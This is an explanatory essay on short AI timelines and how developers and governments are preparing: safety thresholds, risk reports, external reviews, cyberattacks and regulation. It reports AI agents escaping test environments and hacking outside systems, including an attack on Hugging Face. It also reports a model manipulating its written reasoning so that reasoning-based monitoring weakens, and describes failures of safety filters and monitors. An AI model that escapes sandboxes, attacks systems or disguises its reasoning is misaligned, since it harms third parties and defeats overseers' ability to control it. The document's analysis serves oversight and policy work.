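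People who want to reduce the risk should therefore choose plans that can succeed within that time. For people without technical skills, Jurkovic recommends persuading AI companies to slow down voluntarily or persuading California to require it. Lobbying the federal government becomes a third option if an incident occurs that is roughly ten times as severe as an earlier one involving the AI company Hugging Face. Independent technical researchers could develop the measurements that a pause would need, or investigate incidents inside AI companies. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that are unlikely to succeed so soon.

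The conclusion depends heavily on the forecast, and Jurkovic's forecast has changed twice this year. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, published in December 2024, Jurkovic (2024) expected AI that could do 95% of the remote work of 2022 to arrive around the end of 2027. In February 2026, Jurkovic added a note moving the date to the end of 2029 and describing the predictions for 2025 as "a bit too bullish". After METR's report on Anthropic in November, Jurkovic returned to a date around the end of 2027. Someone who followed each forecast would have started a three-year project in February and abandoned it in November.

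The original post also shows the downside of preparing for one particular future. It predicted that the US government would take control of AI companies in late 2026, in a form close to nationalisation. It advised readers to stay out of debt and avoid unnecessary foreign contacts so that they could qualify for security clearances. The takeover hasn't happened, so some readers may have given up useful contacts for nothing.

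To see when a short plan is better, suppose someone has to choose between a nine-month campaign and a three-year research project. The numbers are invented scores for how much good each would do.

| Plan | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month campaign | 10 | 4 |
| Three-year project | 0 | 12 |

The campaign is better if the chance of fast progress is above 44%. The campaign's expected score is 7.6 at 60% and 5.8 at 30%, while the project's is 4.8 and 8.4. Forecasters who had read METR's report on Anthropic still disagreed about whether fast progress was more likely than not, so well-informed people could reasonably choose either plan.

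If progress is slow, people who dropped long projects will have lost staff and expertise that take years to rebuild. A hurried law might entrench a measure that doesn't work, and campaigners who warned of a 12-month deadline might find it harder to persuade people next time.

People who work on AI safety don't all have to make the same choice. Each of the first ten people on a neglected campaign will probably achieve more than the hundredth person on a long research project. If Jurkovic is right that few people are working on fast plans, some others have good reason to switch to them even if the chance of fast progress is well below half, though the case for everyone switching is much weaker.

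## What have developers and governments prepared, and has it worked?

A preparation works if someone notices the new capability in time and has a response ready. Anthropic says it has now reached one of the capability thresholds in its safety policy, which provides the best test so far of whether such thresholds work.

### Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matches capability thresholds with safeguards. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026 as two conditions:

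- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- Automation of the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A single model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to that.

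Whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on the baseline. Suppose a capability index now rises by 22 points a year. If it used to rise by 10 points in an average year, progress is 2.2 times as fast. If it rose by 12 points in its best earlier year, progress is only 1.8 times as fast, and the company hasn't met the threshold.

Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that its threshold refers to doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, because its earlier wording could have meant doubling researchers' productivity instead. Cotra estimates that researchers may have to work about ten times as fast to double the rate of progress, so a threshold based on doubling productivity would have been reached much earlier.

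### Did Anthropic notice in time?

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in force at the time, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended adding measures that would give earlier warning.

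The next risk report, in August, covered models up to 15 July. By then, Anthropic's most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2.

The private version expressed less certainty. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said Anthropic had plausibly already crossed what it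 called the company's "early warning threshold". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

Nobody can measure research acceleration precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. METR's later estimate of a doubling had a range of about 1.3 to 3. A yes-or-no threshold is therefore hard to apply when the acceleration is close to it. A company could instead commit to act once it estimates, say, a 25% chance that it has crossed the threshold.

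Anthropic's public position then changed within about two weeks, in successive versions of the prospectus for its planned sale of shares:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected |

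If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, it took almost four months to say so, long enough for time horizons to double at the recent rate. If it hadn't crossed by then, the November decision may have been on time or even early, since Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models. That approach makes sense, because benchmark trends show acceleration only after the faster research has happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectations. Zinner points out that the company didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted forecasts of this kind from METR's assessment.

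Anthropic has also had a lot of control over outside reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR expects different terms in future, now that Anthropic has agreed to give embedded evaluators more access.

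### Was the response ready?

Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Other parts were less advanced. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it doesn't expect to finish a policy framework on the pace of AI development until 15 January 2027, about two months after meeting the threshold.

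Even a finished safeguard may not be working. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. thezvi describes another failure, in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by incidents at OpenAI. Regularly sending a harmless test request through every route to the model would be an easy way to detect missing filters.

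### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, called the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework, but their thresholds for AI research are quite different. This comparison uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's:

| Developer | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress, or one model could replace all research staff |
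| OpenAI, "high" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, "critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or progress is five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could replace a research team at a similar cost |

If AI had doubled a company's progress, the company would have met Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but would be far from OpenAI's "critical" level. A company's claim that it has not reached its critical threshold therefore means little unless readers know how that company defines it.

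*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking, and that Astra then became the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI therefore noticed the capability before most customers could use it. But a check before release can't prevent harm during testing. A few weeks before the launch, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training after the attack and restricted internal access further when it saw early evidence of Astra's hacking ability.

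One of OpenAI's main safeguards is reading a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that staff can rely on this less and less. Astra can manipulate that reasoning, and some models can complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory and outside auditors to enforce them.

### Anthropic's November delays

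On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced several voluntary steps in an essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) better and to improve alignment. No safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

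The AI Futures Project estimated how much such measures would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. Waiting periods have a larger effect if companies keep using them:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
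|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians are very uncertain. The second row also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

A six-week delay can have such a small effect because other research continues. As a simplified example, suppose the new model would make research 6% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, the developer loses 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. Repeating the delay for every new model has a larger effect because each model's benefit arrives late.

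The training delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic six more weeks to improve security before it has new weights that somebody might steal, rather than to postpone capabilities. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It can be substantial in that sense even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The real test will be in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether it has met its higher standard or needs to wait longer.

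Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. The US lead is too short for that, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough.

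### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

Twelve days before Amodei's essay, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it made the change. First, its models often came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. In biology, for example, they passed most of the quick tests, but a laboratory trial gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company probably could not provide some safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently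 not possible". Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Anthropic is right that a commitment it can't meet offers little protection. But freedom to pause isn't a commitment, because nobody outside the company can predict when Anthropic will use it. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without being obliged to, but the company chose the delay's length and conditions itself.

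thezvi had predicted in August that a company would change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Anthropic did declare its research threshold met, which counts against that prediction, although by then meeting it had fewer automatic consequences.

### HAWK: a weakness found before deployment

Some capability gains arrive before anyone has set a threshold for them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message or a software update. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours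 and used about $100,000 of computing.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Cutting strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

The response was quick because nobody had deployed HAWK. If it had become a standard, companies might have needed years to replace it in their products. The standards process already included a long review before deployment and other candidates to fall back on, so nobody had to predict when AI would find such an attack. Still, the outcome depended on who found the weakness, because a criminal group could have afforded $100,000 and would have had good reason to keep the attack secret until people were using HAWK.

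### The autumn cyberattacks

Many organisations were less well prepared for ordinary hacking. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop reported that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

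Nippon.com reported a similar rise in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen roughly eightfold. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but not all of them.

Some warning had come by mid-August, when METR reported that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sharply accelerated and OpenAI was already holding Astra back because of its hacking ability. A few weeks' warning is enough to install overdue security updates, but not to replace old machines. Official warnings about the attacks came later. The UK agency's report appeared almost three months after the rise began. Newsweek reported that the FBI warned on 5 December about AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, which had been under way since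 at least October.

The UK agency's finding is encouraging because the defences already exist, but they have to stop a larger share of attacks as attacks become more frequent. An organisation that faces 100 attacks a month and stops 99% of them lets one through. If attacks rise eightfold, eight will get through, and the organisation would have to stop about 99.9% to get back to one. Limits on the release of leading models also give little protection against attackers who use open models.

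### Can governments act within a year?

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Some legal steps are much faster than others, though:

| Legal step | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
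| EU AI Act, from entry into force to those powers | August 2024 to August 2026 | 2 years |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months |
| EU, from enforcement powers to the first planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | August to December 2026 | 4 months |

SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish their safety frameworks, shows that a legislature can pass an AI law within a year. But California's legislators could build on the earlier debate over a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

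Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

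These powers may not be enough to change what companies do within a year. An investigation that opens in December could easily take many months, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. Fines are also fairly small for a fast-growing company, since 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. The Commission could in principle restrict sales before a model became widespread, which could cost the company far more.

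Amodei proposes a US law that would require government agencies or licensed organisations to test frontier models. Companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Lifland supports these measures but expects disputes over decisions to block a model, because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

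The rules on internal use are essential for dealing with research acceleration, because a government that tested models only before release could miss the period in which a model was already helping to build its successor. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it.

If Congress took as long as the EU did, such a law would come far too late for a capability that is 6 to 12 months away. A government can act that quickly mainly by using powers it already has, so it would help to pass a general law early and let an agency adjust the details. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially without a new law.

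Older laws can also help. Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. US securities law requires companies to tell investors about important risks before selling them shares, which is probably why the public found out as early as it did.
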